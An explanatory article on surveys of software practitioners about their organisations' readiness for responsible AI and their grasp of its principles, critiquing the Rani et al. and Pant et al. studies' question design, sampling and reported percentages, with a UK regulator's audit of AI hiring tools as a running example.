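# How software practitioners rate their organisations' readiness for responsible AI and their own grasp of its principles

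## What the surveys ask and whom they ask

Responsible AI means building and running artificial intelligence systems in line with stated ethical principles and the law. Much of this work falls to practitioners, meaning the software engineers, data scientists, testers and managers who make the systems. Since about 2020, researchers have surveyed them on whether their employers are ready to build AI responsibly, how well they understand the principles, and whether the guidance they get is useful. The answers are self-reports about the respondents or their companies, so it helps to know what the questions refer to and how the researchers found respondents.

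The field has not fully settled on a definition of responsible AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, took as its first research question whether an agreed definition exists. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of publication patterns, describes it as "a socio-technical ecosystem". In practice, people tend to encounter responsible AI as a list of ethical principles, which are general standards that an AI system should meet. Microsoft lists six, while *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) lists nine, including human control of technology. Privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability appear on both lists and in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute.

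### Four principles and one hiring tool

Hardly anyone objects to those four words in the abstract. An engineer's obligations under them are easier to see in a particular system, such as software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited makers of AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024 and made 296 recommendations. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes what the auditors saw.

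For engineers, privacy is largely a matter of what data they store and when they delete it. A ranking may need work history and qualifications but not a photograph, yet a few providers were storing photographs. One provider that the auditors praised collected no more than ten years of job experience. Problems with deletion can be harder to notice. Another company promised to keep profiles for one year, but its system restarted that period whenever a profile changed, so it in effect kept most of its database forever.

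Many of the audited companies tested for fairness with the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If the software puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails. At 40 women it would just pass. Passing is limited evidence of fairness, since the rule doesn't check whether the software picked the right men and the right women. The engineer also has to know the applicants' sex and ethnicity to run the test, which conflicts with collecting as little data as possible. Several companies guessed both instead, often from people's names. The ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for the purpose and often unlawful, and preferred an optional questionnaire that applicants fill in themselves.

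Transparency means applicants can find out that software is scoring them, what information it uses, and roughly how it turns that information into a score. In one case, a vendor's privacy policy referred applicants to the employer's policy, which referred them back to the vendor's. Engineers also face a design problem, because adding data points can make a score more accurate but harder to explain.

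Accountability is mostly paperwork that people consult after something has gone wrong. Someone has to assess the risks to applicants before the system processes their data, record which trade-offs the team made and why, and get a senior person to sign. The contract has to state what the vendor and the employer are each responsible for. Some vendors had tried to make the employers who bought the tool responsible for everything. In the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than 30 employers up to January 2026, the regulator concluded that many were probably letting software make hiring decisions with no meaningful human involvement. UK law requires extra safeguards for such decisions, and the employers did not seem to have all of them in place.

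An engineer could be good at the first of these jobs and never have attempted the last, but a single rating for "responsible AI" combines them all.

Companies, researchers and governments have produced a great many aids for this work, and the word framework can cover any of them:

- A company guideline sets out what an employer expects of its systems, as Microsoft's six principles do.
- A checklist turns such expectations into items for a team to go through at set points in a project.
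- A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and records its purpose, its test results and its known limits.
- A fairness toolkit, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, is software that computes measures like the selection-rate comparison above.
- NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary procedure, now under revision, that divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

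"Methodologies" and "frameworks" can refer to very different things. NIST even warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions it lists "do not constitute a checklist". When Rani and colleagues asked people how effective their organisation's "methodologies or frameworks" were, one respondent may have been thinking of a page of principles on the company intranet and another of a software library.

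### Awareness, knowledge, attitude

Questions about respondents' own grasp of the subject have a similar problem. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) separate three things that questionnaires often treat as one. Awareness is recognising that responsible AI concepts exist, matter and bear on the organisation's work, whether or not one's own job includes acting on them. Knowledge is the skill and training needed to deal with the issues in practice. Attitude is how far practitioners and organisations value the principles when these compete with something else, such as speed to market or model accuracy.

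The hiring tool illustrates the difference between awareness, knowledge and attitude. An engineer has awareness if they have read that ranking software can put women at a disadvantage and see that this could apply to their own product. Knowledge means being able to work out the selection rates, notice that there are too few older applicants to test anything, and choose a sensible correction. Attitude shows in whether the engineer would hold back the release if the ratio of selection rates came out at 0.7 the day before. Someone can have awareness without knowledge, and according to Deng and colleagues, awareness has grown faster than skill. An expert in fairness metrics could also release the tool despite the low ratio.

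Rani and colleagues asked, "How would you rate your understanding of ethical software/AI principles?" "Understanding" could mean either awareness or knowledge, and the paper uses both words when it reports the answers. A neighbouring item asked both whether respondents were aware of any AI regulations in their region and how these affected their work. Its scale ran from "significantly hinders" to "significantly facilitates", with no obvious place for someone who had never heard of any regulation.

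Organisational preparedness is how ready respondents think their employer is to put responsible AI principles into practice. Unlike a rating of one's own understanding, it is a judgement about what other people have set up, would pay for and would do under pressure. The two ratings measure different things, and a high score on one is little guide to the other. A very capable engineer can work for a company with no review process and no time for testing, while a company with an ethics board, mandatory training and model cards can still employ plenty of people who couldn't say what the four-fifths rule is.

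### What a 3 means

Most of these questions are Likert items, a term survey researchers now use loosely for any question with an ordered scale of answers, usually from 1 to 5. Rani and colleagues asked, "How prepared is your organization to integrate RAI [responsible AI] principles?" A 1 meant "not prepared at all" and a 5 meant "very well prepared". The paper gives no wording for 2, 3 and 4, so respondents had to decide for themselves what those meant.

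A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, and two people may not put it in the same place. Averages are therefore risky. Ten respondents who all choose 3 have a mean of 3, and so do five who choose 1 and five who choose 5, although the second group is sharply divided. Counts for each level are safer, but a 3 is still ambiguous. It might mean that the organisation is moderately prepared, that it is well prepared on privacy and poorly prepared on fairness, or that the respondent didn't know and wanted to move on.

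To answer the item well, a respondent would need to know:

1. Which principles the question covers, and what each would require of the employer's own products.
2. Which AI systems the company builds or buys, including those in departments the respondent never deals with.
3. What policies, reviews, training and tools the company has.
4. Whether teams use them when a deadline is close.
5. What the law requires of the company.
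6. What a very well prepared company looks like, so that a 5 has something to refer to.

The head of a ten-person firm might manage most of this, but a tester in a company of 10,000 probably couldn't answer beyond the second line. The ICO's auditors, who had a similar question about each hiring-tool company, read its policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and went through design documents. They found that several companies had wrongly described themselves as processors, which merely handle data on a client's instructions, when they were controllers with the full set of duties, and had not complied with those duties. An employee who shared the company's mistake could have answered 5 in good faith.

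### Where the respondents come from

Even with perfect questions, a survey's results depend on who answers. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) defines the population as everyone the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, the sampling frame as a list (usually incomplete) of its members, and the sample as the group the researcher studies. In a simple random sample, everyone on the list has an equal chance of selection, which in practice means using a random number generator. Stopping passers-by on a street corner or posting a link on social media does not produce a random sample.

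Random sampling requires a list of the population, and no such list exists for software developers. Baltes and Ralph write that there is "nothing like a phone book" of them, for the world or even for a single country. AI practitioners are even harder to list. No licence or register identifies them, and job titles are an unreliable guide, since a product manager may decide more about a hiring tool than the machine learning engineer does. Researchers therefore decide for each survey who counts. Rani and colleagues' respondents included quality assurance engineers as well as data scientists. Researchers studying a single company can sample from its staff list, but their results then describe only that company.

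Researchers survey the practitioners they can reach, which is called convenience sampling. It is quick and cheap and needs no list of the whole population. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on the difficulties of surveying developers, described many findings in the field as resting on such samples. Researchers often also ask respondents to pass the questionnaire on, which is called snowball sampling. This reaches people the researchers would never have found, but it favours the well connected, who tend to pass things on to people like themselves. Rani and colleagues used both methods. They wrote to their contacts in the technology industry and posted the questionnaire on Reddit, Stack Overflow and LinkedIn and in professional groups. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about responsible AI are quite likely to care about the subject already.

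The other common way to recruit participants is through a paid panel, a pool of people who answer surveys for money. Prolific is the panel used most often in this literature. Researchers filter its members by what they report about themselves, but in early 2022 no filter picked out software engineers directly, according to *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific* (2022). The paper suggested combining filters for programming skills, knowledge of software development techniques, daily use of technology at work and a good record in earlier surveys. This left more than 15,500 people out of over 150,000, but didn't guarantee that they were all engineers. What members report can be badly wrong. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) screened people who said they programmed in Node.js, a common tool for running JavaScript, and found that only 27% met its criteria.

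Since then, panels have faced a newer problem, as respondents may have a chatbot write their answers. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, re-examined four of their own Prolific surveys from 2025 and 2026. In the one that covered software professionals, two researchers read the free-text answers and marked 9 of 128 respondents as suspicious. An automated detector flagged ten others whom the readers had accepted as genuine, so the true number is unknown. Removing the nine changed the multiple-choice results the team compared by at most 3.5 percentage points. That is mildly reassuring for Likert items, but it leaves open whether the remaining 119 were all practitioners.

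Such surveys are still useful despite these limits. Baltes and Ralph criticise people who dismiss every non-random sample, and they point out that a random sample can also be unrepresentative if it is small or comes from a skewed list. They also argue that a large, varied sample that isn't random can support a claim about how two things are related, for example that people who have had ethics training rate their employers higher, but not a point estimate, such as the share of all practitioners who think their employer is prepared. Many of the surveys are not large, however. Deng and colleagues counted 28 papers that used surveys, with an average of about 200 respondents, and only 9 of their 161 papers included anyone from Asia.

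## A survey of 51 practitioners on preparedness, principles and frameworks

The survey by Rani and colleagues had 51 respondents, about a quarter of the average sample in the review by Deng and colleagues, so it can't settle much by itself. It is useful because the researchers asked the same people how ready their employer is, how well they understand the principles, and how well their employer's frameworks work. The researchers also interviewed practitioners, who were noticeably less content than the survey respondents.

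Rani and three colleagues work at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. They released the paper in January 2025 and presented it that May in Ottawa, in the industrial practice track of the International Conference on Software Engineering. Their supplementary material dates from 2024, so the answers are at least about two years old. They mainly wanted to know how people make decisions when they build AI responsibly, how this differs from building conventional software, what newer roles such as data scientist and AI ethicist contribute, and how far personal values matter. Of the 16 rating questions in their charts, one concerns preparedness and one concerns frameworks.

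### Interviews, questionnaire and validation

The researchers first interviewed seven people for 45 to 75 minutes each, with two interviewers in each session, after a pilot to clear up ambiguous questions. All seven came from the researchers' industrial network and had at least five years' experience. They ranged from a machine learning engineer at a company of ten to a senior product manager at a company of 10,000. Four gave their main expertise as software rather than software and AI, but one of them was a head of AI development, so these labels aren't very reliable. The researchers stopped at seven because they were no longer hearing anything new, which qualitative researchers call saturation. That is a fair reason to stop, but it shows saturation only within their own network.

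The questionnaire was meant to check the interview findings with more people. It combined five-point ratings with free-text questions and stayed open for about six weeks. Of the 51 people who answered, 55% were men and 40% were women.

Finally, one interviewer presented the results to four people the researchers considered experts in AI development. Two were data scientists at companies of roughly 20,000 people, one was a specialist at a company of 3,000, and one was the chief technology officer of a seven-person healthcare company. One of the data scientists had two and a half years' experience, half of what the researchers required of their interviewees. The researchers call this step static validation, meaning that the experts comment on the findings but nobody tries the recommendations on a real project. All four heard the findings before commenting, and the researchers concede that their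 questions could have led the experts towards agreement.

### How many could judge AI practice

Of the 51 respondents, 26 (51%) worked in software development, 14 (27.5%) worked in both software and AI, and 11 worked in other fields. If none of the 26 software developers worked in AI, then between 14 and 25 respondents had AI work of their own to judge, depending on how many of the 11 did.

Job titles show a similar pattern. Twenty respondents were software developers or engineers and five were quality assurance engineers, while seven were data scientists and three were AI developers. Job titles may understate how many respondents knew about their organisation's AI practices. A software developer who maintains the part of a hiring tool that displays the ranking could attend the same meetings as the people who train the model, and have a good idea of whether anybody tests it for fairness.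 But the questionnaire also went to developers at companies that build no AI.

The question about understanding refers to "ethical software/AI principles", so a web developer could answer it from experience with data protection, without thinking about AI. The questions about preparedness and frameworks mention only responsible AI. The same developer would have to rate how ready the company is for something it may not do. The scales, as the paper gives them, had no "does not apply" option, so some of the 3s could come from people whose organisations don't work with AI.

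### What they answered

Six of the ratings bear on preparedness, understanding and the help that people get at work.

| Question | Scale, from 1 to 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "How prepared is your organization to integrate RAI principles?" | Not prepared at all to very well prepared | Centred on 3 and 4 |
| "How would you rate your understanding of ethical software/AI principles?" | Very poor to excellent | Mostly moderate to good |
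| "How effective are the methodologies or frameworks your organization uses to ensure RAI development?" | Not effective to very effective | Mostly 3, with fewer 4s and 5s |
| How good the organisation's decision-making process is when it develops responsible AI | Very poor to excellent | Mostly positive |
| "How effective is your organization's ethical software/AI development training?" | Not effective to very effective | Mostly 3 or 4, with more 1s than 5s |
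| How often the respondent works with non-technical experts, such as ethicists or lawyers, in AI projects | Never to always | About 30% never, nearly 4% always |

The paper reports the results for preparedness, understanding and frameworks in words and a chart, without percentages. The chart has one horizontal bar per question, with low ratings to the left of a centre line and high ratings to the right. It shows where the answers cluster but not how many people chose each rating. For full demographic details, the paper refers readers to supplementary material on Zenodo, an open research archive.

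The missing counts matter most for preparedness. The paper describes respondents' view of their organisations as "generally positive", which is fair if 30 people chose 4 and ten chose 3. If ten chose 4 and 30 chose 3, most respondents put their employer at the midpoint, and "undecided" would be more accurate. Exact counts would show which description fits, though the survey would still be imprecise, because even a random sample of 51 can miss a share near one half by about 14 percentage points either way.

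The authors suggest that awareness is growing, because respondents rated their understanding as moderate to good and felt strongly responsible for the ethical effects of their work. But a survey taken at one point in time can't show growth. A study by Emmanuelle Vaast, described by Deng and colleagues, provides better evidence. The same 26 practitioners were interviewed in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. However, more than 120 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review found that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the expertise for it. A respondent could understand the principles well and still lack that expertise.

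A good understanding may also cover only some of the principles. One interviewee, a full-stack engineer at a company of 9,000, said users' data privacy came to mind first, followed by transparency, security, ethics and bias. Rani and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that pressing worries about privacy and data security may draw attention away from transparency and accountability. This is a little odd, because they also report that participants gave those two values more weight than others, though people can neglect something they think is important. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, an interview study of 25 practitioners, also found that transparency and accountability got less attention in practice, although there practitioners attended to fairness, inclusiveness and reliability. Somebody who rates their understanding as a 4 might be thinking mainly of the principles they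 deal with every week.

Employers did worst on training. Most answers were still 3 or 4, but more people chose the lowest rating, 1, than the highest. Here too, a 1 could come from someone who took a useless course or from someone whose company has never offered one, and these problems have different remedies.

Answers about working with other professions show the widest gap between opinion and practice. Two thirds of respondents (about 34 people) rated interdisciplinary collaboration at 4 or 5 on a scale of how critical it is for responsible AI, and nobody called it "not critical". Yet about 15 people said they never worked with non-technical experts in AI projects, and only two said they always did. The "never" answers are more informative than the "always" answers, because few engineers need a lawyer for every task. But a developer with no AI projects would also have to choose "never",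 and the paper doesn't break the answers down by field to show how many of the 15 were in that position.

Two other subjects each appear twice in the charts, in slightly different words. Both times, respondents reported feeling highly responsible for ethical implications and said that conflicting values within a team had a moderate effect on its decisions. They seem to have answered consistently, unless the researchers charted the same answers twice.

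### Two questions about regulation in one

Respondents varied widely in their answers to the item covering both their awareness of AI regulation and its effect on their work. A notable number said regulation made their work easier, while others said it got in the way or made no real difference.

Survey designers usually fix a double question like this by splitting it, first asking whether respondents know of any regulation and then asking only those who say yes about its effect. The combined question can't measure awareness, and its measure of effect includes people who had no basis for answering.

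This otherwise small flaw matters because the paper's discussion builds on the result, citing the mixed views on regulation as an indication that organisations lack operational frameworks, strategies and resources. That does not follow, since people may disagree about regulation because they live under different laws or build different things. A developer of hiring software, for example, has more legal duties than a developer of photo filters, and could find them a nuisance even in a company with excellent procedures. The study's evidence for missing frameworks comes mostly from the interviews.

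### Prepared, but without the means

Interviewees asked for clearer ethical guidelines, standard frameworks, structured in-house checklists, certification and more practical training. They also wanted better data, including test data for checking ethical problems. The obstacles they listed included time, cost, poor data, companies' reluctance to pay for ethical work, and colleagues who did not understand the issues. The machine learning engineer at the ten-person company said that their talk of ethics in AI "purely comes from my personal views".

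Rani and colleagues conclude that there is "a distinct lack of operational frameworks and resources". An operational framework sets out what a team should do at a given point in a project, which a statement that the company values fairness does not. For the hiring tool in the previous section, it might specify who runs the selection-rate test, before which releases, and who can stop a release if the tool fails.

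The survey respondents considered their organisations fairly well prepared, while the interviewees described organisations that had little of what preparation would involve. Respondents rated frameworks lower than preparedness, which explains part of the difference. But a rating of 3 doesn't mean they thought frameworks were missing, so the rest still needs explaining.

Survey respondents may have flattered their employers. The authors acknowledge this risk, which they call social desirability bias, and they kept the answers anonymous to reduce it. But the interviewees had more reason to be polite, because two researchers who knew their identities questioned and recorded them, and they were still more critical than the survey respondents. Flattery would presumably also have raised the ratings for training. It may have raised the preparedness score a little, but it is a poor explanation for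 the difference between the survey and the interviews.

People can also overrate an employer unintentionally, because they tend to answer broad questions generously. In 2021, the consultancy BCG asked executives for one overall judgement of their organisation's progress on responsible AI, and 35% said they had fully implemented it. BCG then scored each organisation from the same executive's answers to 21 detailed questions. According to BCG's *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity*, 55% of organisations had rated themselves higher than their detailed answers justified. The exact share deserves some caution, because BCG designed the scoring and sells advice on the subject. But the same executives gave both sets of answers, so the gap can't be due to a difference between samples. The preparedness question in the Swedish survey is similarly broad, and the question about frameworks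 is somewhat more specific, so one would expect higher ratings for preparedness.

The two groups also differed in who took part. Interviewees all had at least five years' experience and included a head of AI development, while the questionnaire was open to anyone who followed a link. Experienced people who work on AI may know about gaps that a tester in another department never sees. If this were the main reason, the 14 respondents who worked in both software and AI should have rated preparedness lower than the 26 in software development, but the paper doesn't give ratings by field. Four of the seven interviewees gave software as their expertise, much the same proportion as in the survey, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

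The interviews also covered different ground. Two of the four themes the researchers drew from them were the resources interviewees needed and the challenges they faced. People who discuss what they need will describe what they lack, even at a well-run company. An engineer could want a better checklist and still give their employer a 4. Some complaints may also have been about the industry rather than the interviewee's own workplace.

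Many organisations seem to have a policy but no procedure for carrying it out, which would explain most of the answers. Respondents mostly said that their ethical values matched their organisation's ethical guidelines, which suggests they thought such guidelines existed. But they gave frameworks a 3, and more of them gave training the lowest rating than the highest. An employee of a company with published principles and an ethics statement from the chief executive might well call it prepared, but struggle to name anything that helps when selection rates look wrong. The four validators agreed that organisations needed a structured framework, and added that it should be concrete, use narrative and change over time.

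Most respondents were also positive about their organisation's decision-making process for responsible AI. This result doesn't fit, because a decision-making process is a procedure. Perhaps they were thinking of ordinary project meetings, where colleagues reach sensible decisions without a written method. Or perhaps their companies had more procedure than the interviewees' companies did. Comparing each person's ratings for preparedness, frameworks and decision-making would help to tell, because it would show whether the people who called their employer prepared also found its frameworks mediocre.

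Later research makes the gap between policy and procedure more plausible, though it can't show what these 51 people meant. Deng and colleagues found that companies have increasingly adopted formal internal policies, and in some cases mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. But practitioners in several studies from 2024 and 2025 struggled to turn their company's policies into steps that fit their daily engineering work. More than 100 papers in the review described aids to responsible AI as too abstract for real projects. Many company programmes are also young. In a 2025 BCG survey, nearly a third were less than a year old and another 40% were one to three years old. A programme in its first year may well have a committee and principles but no tested way of applying them.

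### Engineers with two specialties

Rani and colleagues recommend that an ethics review board follow each AI project throughout its life. They also recommend that teams check data sources and algorithms for bias, document what they do, consult the people affected, give users a way to raise concerns, and keep monitoring systems after release. The validators thought monitoring worthwhile, but one said it depended on whether the organisation could pay for it, and another on the type of project.

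The paper's most distinctive proposal is for professionals with "H-shaped" (or "π-shaped") competence, meaning deep expertise in both a technical field and ethics. An H-shaped engineer working on the hiring tool could build the ranking model and also judge whether guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names is acceptable. The paper argues that engineers and ethicists find it hard to work together because their professions have different values and ways of talking, and that people who know both fields could help. It also favours having such people in ethical leadership roles.

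The validators liked the idea but doubted it would work for everyone. The data scientist at a technology company said it should be desirable rather than mandatory, because not everyone with a technical background will want the training. The data scientist in finance thought one person could have both kinds of expertise but would find it hard to do both jobs well. The chief technology officer of the healthcare company suggested a more modest aim, that engineers should understand the basic principles and know whom to consult when they face a dilemma.

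That last suggestion asks much less of engineers, who would need only awareness, in the previous section's sense, and could leave much of the knowledge to specialists. It is probably more realistic for most teams, since ethics, law and machine learning each take years to learn. But it only works if engineers have specialists to consult, and about 30% of the survey respondents had never worked with such experts on AI projects. Deng and colleagues found repeated reports that companies have too few people in policy-oriented responsible AI roles and that these jobs are often insecure. A company of seven would almost certainly have to pay an outside expert.

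## A survey of 100 AI practitioners on familiarity with ethics

Engineers need to have heard of the basic principles before they can apply them or know when to call a specialist. In *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) asked 100 AI practitioners whether they were familiar with these principles. The answers are dated, since they were collected between October 2022 and February 2023, the period in which ChatGPT was released. But the researchers published their full questionnaire and a percentage for most answers, whereas Rani and colleagues mostly described where the answers clustered. Some of the published percentages are misleading, but simple arithmetic can correct them.

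The team, most of them at Monash University in Melbourne, had already reviewed earlier research in *Ethics in AI through the Practitioner's View* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2022). They looked for studies in which researchers had asked AI practitioners directly about ethics. Such studies are hard to find because practitioners' views are often a small part of a paper about something else. The team searched four databases, which returned 1,337 articles, and went through 683 of them to find 13 relevant ones. Following citations led to 25 more, for a total of 38. The team sorted the findings into awareness, perception, need, challenge and approach, and designed the survey to follow up on awareness and challenge.

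In the 38 studies, practitioners mostly discussed transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. Those may be the principles they know best, or the ones researchers tend to ask about. The team's search terms included "fairness" but not "explainability", which may have biased the selection of studies. Practitioners who are aware of ethics may still not act on it. In one very small study among the 38, all six practitioners said ethics was useful in AI but that their development practices took no account of it.

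### Mostly newcomers from Prolific

The researchers first advertised the survey on LinkedIn and Twitter. After about two months they had only 17 usable responses, so they recruited the other 83 respondents through Prolific, paying 13.30 Australian dollars for each completed questionnaire.

The researchers used Prolific to find people working full-time or part-time in the information technology sector. That filter would also admit a help-desk worker or a software company's accountant, so most of the screening depended on the questionnaire, which asked for job titles, daily activities and years of experience in AI development. Two attention checks screened out people who weren't reading. Of the 190 people who started, 104 finished. The researchers then removed four who were students, teachers or researchers, or who had no experience of AI development, leaving 100.

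Pant and colleagues' sampling was only partly purposive, although they use that term for it. Purposive sampling means choosing people for their characteristics rather than their availability. The criteria determined who was eligible, but the people who took part were those who happened to see a post or wanted the money.

Most respondents were fairly new to AI development. Of the 100, 28 had less than a year's experience, 43 had one to two years, 19 had three to five, and ten had more. So 71% had two years or less, while Rani and colleagues required their interviewees to have at least five. More than half were 30 or younger. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't verify anyone's experience, because the survey was anonymous. A few months of AI work is easy to claim, and Prolific members had a reason to exaggerate, since the researchers paid only people who belonged to the target group.

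The sample was more varied geographically. Thirty respondents lived in Europe, 28 in Africa, 18 in North America, 12 in Asia, nine in Oceania and three in South America. This spread is unusual in the field. Deng and colleagues report that many papers acknowledge having too many Western, white and male participants, and 71 of the 100 respondents here were also men. But combining countries can hide differences between them. Deng and colleagues describe a comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners saw it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. Twelve respondents from all of Asia are too few to show such differences between countries.

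### How familiar is "familiar"?

In the main question, the 100 respondents rated their familiarity with the concept of ethics in AI development. Thirteen answered "very familiar", 41 "reasonably familiar", 33 "somewhat familiar", 12 "not very familiar" and one "not at all familiar".

The share of practitioners who are familiar with AI ethics depends on which answers count as familiar. Only 13% chose the top answer. Including those who answered "reasonably" raises the share to 54%, and including "somewhat" raises it to 87%. Groups with different interests, such as companies selling ethics training and industry associations, could therefore cite very different figures without misquoting the survey.

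Pant and colleagues write in their abstract that a majority had a reasonable familiarity with the concept. The 54% figure supports this, but in their list of key findings they use "majority" for the 41% alone. They later treat the same 41% as a sign that efforts to raise awareness still fall short. They hadn't set a level that would count as enough, so the figure can support either view.

The 54% figure is probably the best single summary, because people often say they are "somewhat familiar" with something they have only heard of. But "reasonably" and "somewhat" differ only slightly, especially for the many respondents who were probably reading in a second language. The questionnaire also printed a definition of AI ethics just above the question. Someone new to the term could recognise the general idea from the definition and honestly choose "somewhat familiar", so it isn't surprising that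 only one person chose the lowest answer.

### From ticks to people

The next part of the survey is easier to misread. The researchers asked respondents to tick every principle they were aware of from the Australian government's list of eight, with "All" and "None" as further options. The paper reports that the majority were aware of privacy protection and security, and gives a figure of 18.03%.

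The ten percentages in the chart are shares of all the ticks, not of the 100 practitioners. They add up to 100%, which shares of people would hardly ever do when one person can tick several boxes. Privacy's 18.03% also can't be a share of 100 people, because any such share would be a whole number. The figure therefore doesn't mean that fewer than one in five practitioners had heard of privacy as an ethical principle.

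The paper prints only percentages, so the counts of people below are reconstructions. They are based on a total of 355 ticks, which turns all ten percentages into whole numbers. No other total does this without implying that more than 100 people ticked one box. For privacy, 18.03% of 355 is 64 ticks, which means 64 people, since each person could tick the box only once.

| Box | Share of ticks | People who ticked it | Including all who ticked "All" |
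|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection and security | 18.03% | 64 | 76 |
| Reliability and safety | 14.93% | 53 | 65 |
| Human-centred values | 14.93% | 53 | 65 |
| Accountability | 12.68% | 45 | 57 |
| Fairness | 12.11% | 43 | 55 |
| Transparency and explainability | 11.83% | 42 | 54 |
| Human, societal and environmental well-being | 8.17% | 29 | 41 |
| Contestability | 3.38% | 12 | 24 |
| All | 3.38% | 12 | |
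| None | 0.56% | 2 | |

The last column is there because 12 people ticked "All", and some of them may not have ticked the separate boxes as well. If none of them did, 76 people were aware of privacy. If all 12 ticked every box, the number is 64, but that would also mean nobody else had heard of contestability, the ability to challenge an AI system's decisions. That seems unlikely, so the true figures are probably somewhat above the lower ones.

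The order of the principles stays the same, but awareness looks much higher. Between 42 and 54 people knew of transparency, where the paper's figures suggest about 12%, and 12 people claimed to know all eight principles, where the figures suggest about 3%. The paper is correct that a "majority" knew of privacy, although the number beside that word isn't a share of people.

More respondents ticked reliability and human-centred values than accountability, fairness or transparency, even though practitioners in the 38 earlier studies rarely brought up the first two. Respondents only had to recognise each principle, and the questionnaire made that easier by giving a short definition. It defined fairness as "inclusive and accessible system", with no mention of unequal treatment, so an engineer who tests selection rates every week might have hesitated to tick it. Privacy was easier to tick because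 its box also covered data security.

An attention check just before the list may also have influenced the answers. It told respondents to select "Fairness" when asked for the most discussed principle in AI ethics. Any effect can't have been large, since fairness came fifth.

### Workplace rules, the news and university

The same correction applies to a question about what had made people aware of AI ethics, where the percentages fit a total of 272 ticks. Workplace rules and policies, at 23.16%, come to 63 people, followed by news and media (54), personal interest (49), personal experience, for example as a software user (48), professional experience (39) and customer complaints (17).

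Nearly two thirds of respondents had learned about AI ethics at least partly from their employer's rules. Pant and colleagues recommend that companies write policies covering every aspect of AI development and make compliance mandatory. The corrected figure supports this recommendation better than the one they printed. But a rule can raise awareness without teaching much. A workplace ban on putting customer records into training data, for example, might leave an engineer with a firm grasp of one principle and no idea about the other seven. It would help to know whether the 63 recognised more principles than the other respondents, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

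Only two people named university as a reason. The researchers infer that very few universities teach AI ethics, but the answers can't support that conclusion. University wasn't among the listed options, so both people had to think of it themselves and type it in. Most respondents probably just ticked a few of the listed reasons. Many more might have chosen university if it had been listed, since 85 of the 100 held at least a bachelor's degree.

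Respondents also rated how well "formal education/training" had prepared them to implement ethics in AI. Ten said extremely well, 13 very well, 43 moderately, 17 slightly and 17 not at all. These ratings are middling, but they are hard to interpret because the question combined university degrees with other training and, like the training question in the Swedish survey, had no separate answer for people who had never had any.

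### Why privacy is both familiar and hard

Respondents also rated how challenging each principle was to follow when they developed AI. They could answer "no experience", an option that Rani and colleagues' questions lacked. Human-centred values were most often rated "very challenging" (27%), followed by privacy (26%), transparency (24%) and reliability and safety (22%). Each person gave one answer per principle, so these percentages are shares of people.

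Pant and colleagues single out human-centred values as the hardest principle and recommend further research on it, but only one more person named it than named privacy. The principle is also very broad, covering human rights, diversity and individual autonomy, so it is unsurprising that people find it hard to turn into software.

Twelve percent of practitioners rated privacy as the least challenging principle, a larger share than for any other. Practitioners seem to disagree about whether privacy is hard, perhaps because they have different tasks in mind. Deleting old applicant profiles from a hiring tool's database is a well-understood job, but making sure that a trained model can't reveal what was in those profiles is much harder.

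Later interviews support this explanation. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, asked 25 AI developers in Europe to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. Seven ranked memorisation and leakage, where a model reproduces personal data from its training, as the most urgent, and six ranked it as the least urgent. One developer thought keeping personal data out of the training set was a simple solution, while another said that leakage was very hard for developers to control. Some also thought the field knew how to manage data, while others listed this among the hardest problems.

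The developers knew of many protective techniques, but few had used any beyond a handful such as anonymisation. Some admired differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that results reveal little about any one person, but they reported trouble balancing privacy with usefulness. People who have only heard of such a method can't know how awkward it is to apply. Similarly, few respondents in the 2022–23 survey would have had reason to complain about contestability, because few had heard of it and presumably fewer had tried to build it.

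Privacy is probably so well known largely because it is regulated. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies about privacy work on consumer AI products. Most of this work was done to meet legal and company requirements, with little motivation to go further. Few interviewees were aware of the privacy harms specific to AI, and their tools generally didn't address them. Everyone in the study had taken part in privacy work, so practitioners in general may well know less. Compliance can therefore make privacy the one principle everybody has heard of without giving them a method for its difficult parts.

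How companies divide the work may add to the difficulty. *Privy*, a 2025 paper on a tool for assessing privacy risks early in a product's design, notes that privacy responsibilities are often isolated in separate parts of an organisation, and that handing work back and forth can force teams to redo it. A developer in such a company might encounter privacy mainly when a finished feature is sent back for changes.

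### Obstacles in respondents' own words

The most common answer to an open question about the main barriers to ethical AI was human bias, which 41 people mentioned. Many thought developers would pass their prejudices on to their systems, perhaps without noticing. Others worried about unrepresentative data, models whose reasoning nobody can follow, and the difficulty of predicting a system's long-term effects. Several said that people don't agree on what ethics means, particularly across cultures.

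About 20 people mentioned the problem of turning principles into practice. One described it as having to "implement some huge concept onto program written in the programming language". Others mentioned cost and lack of time, including time to understand the principles.

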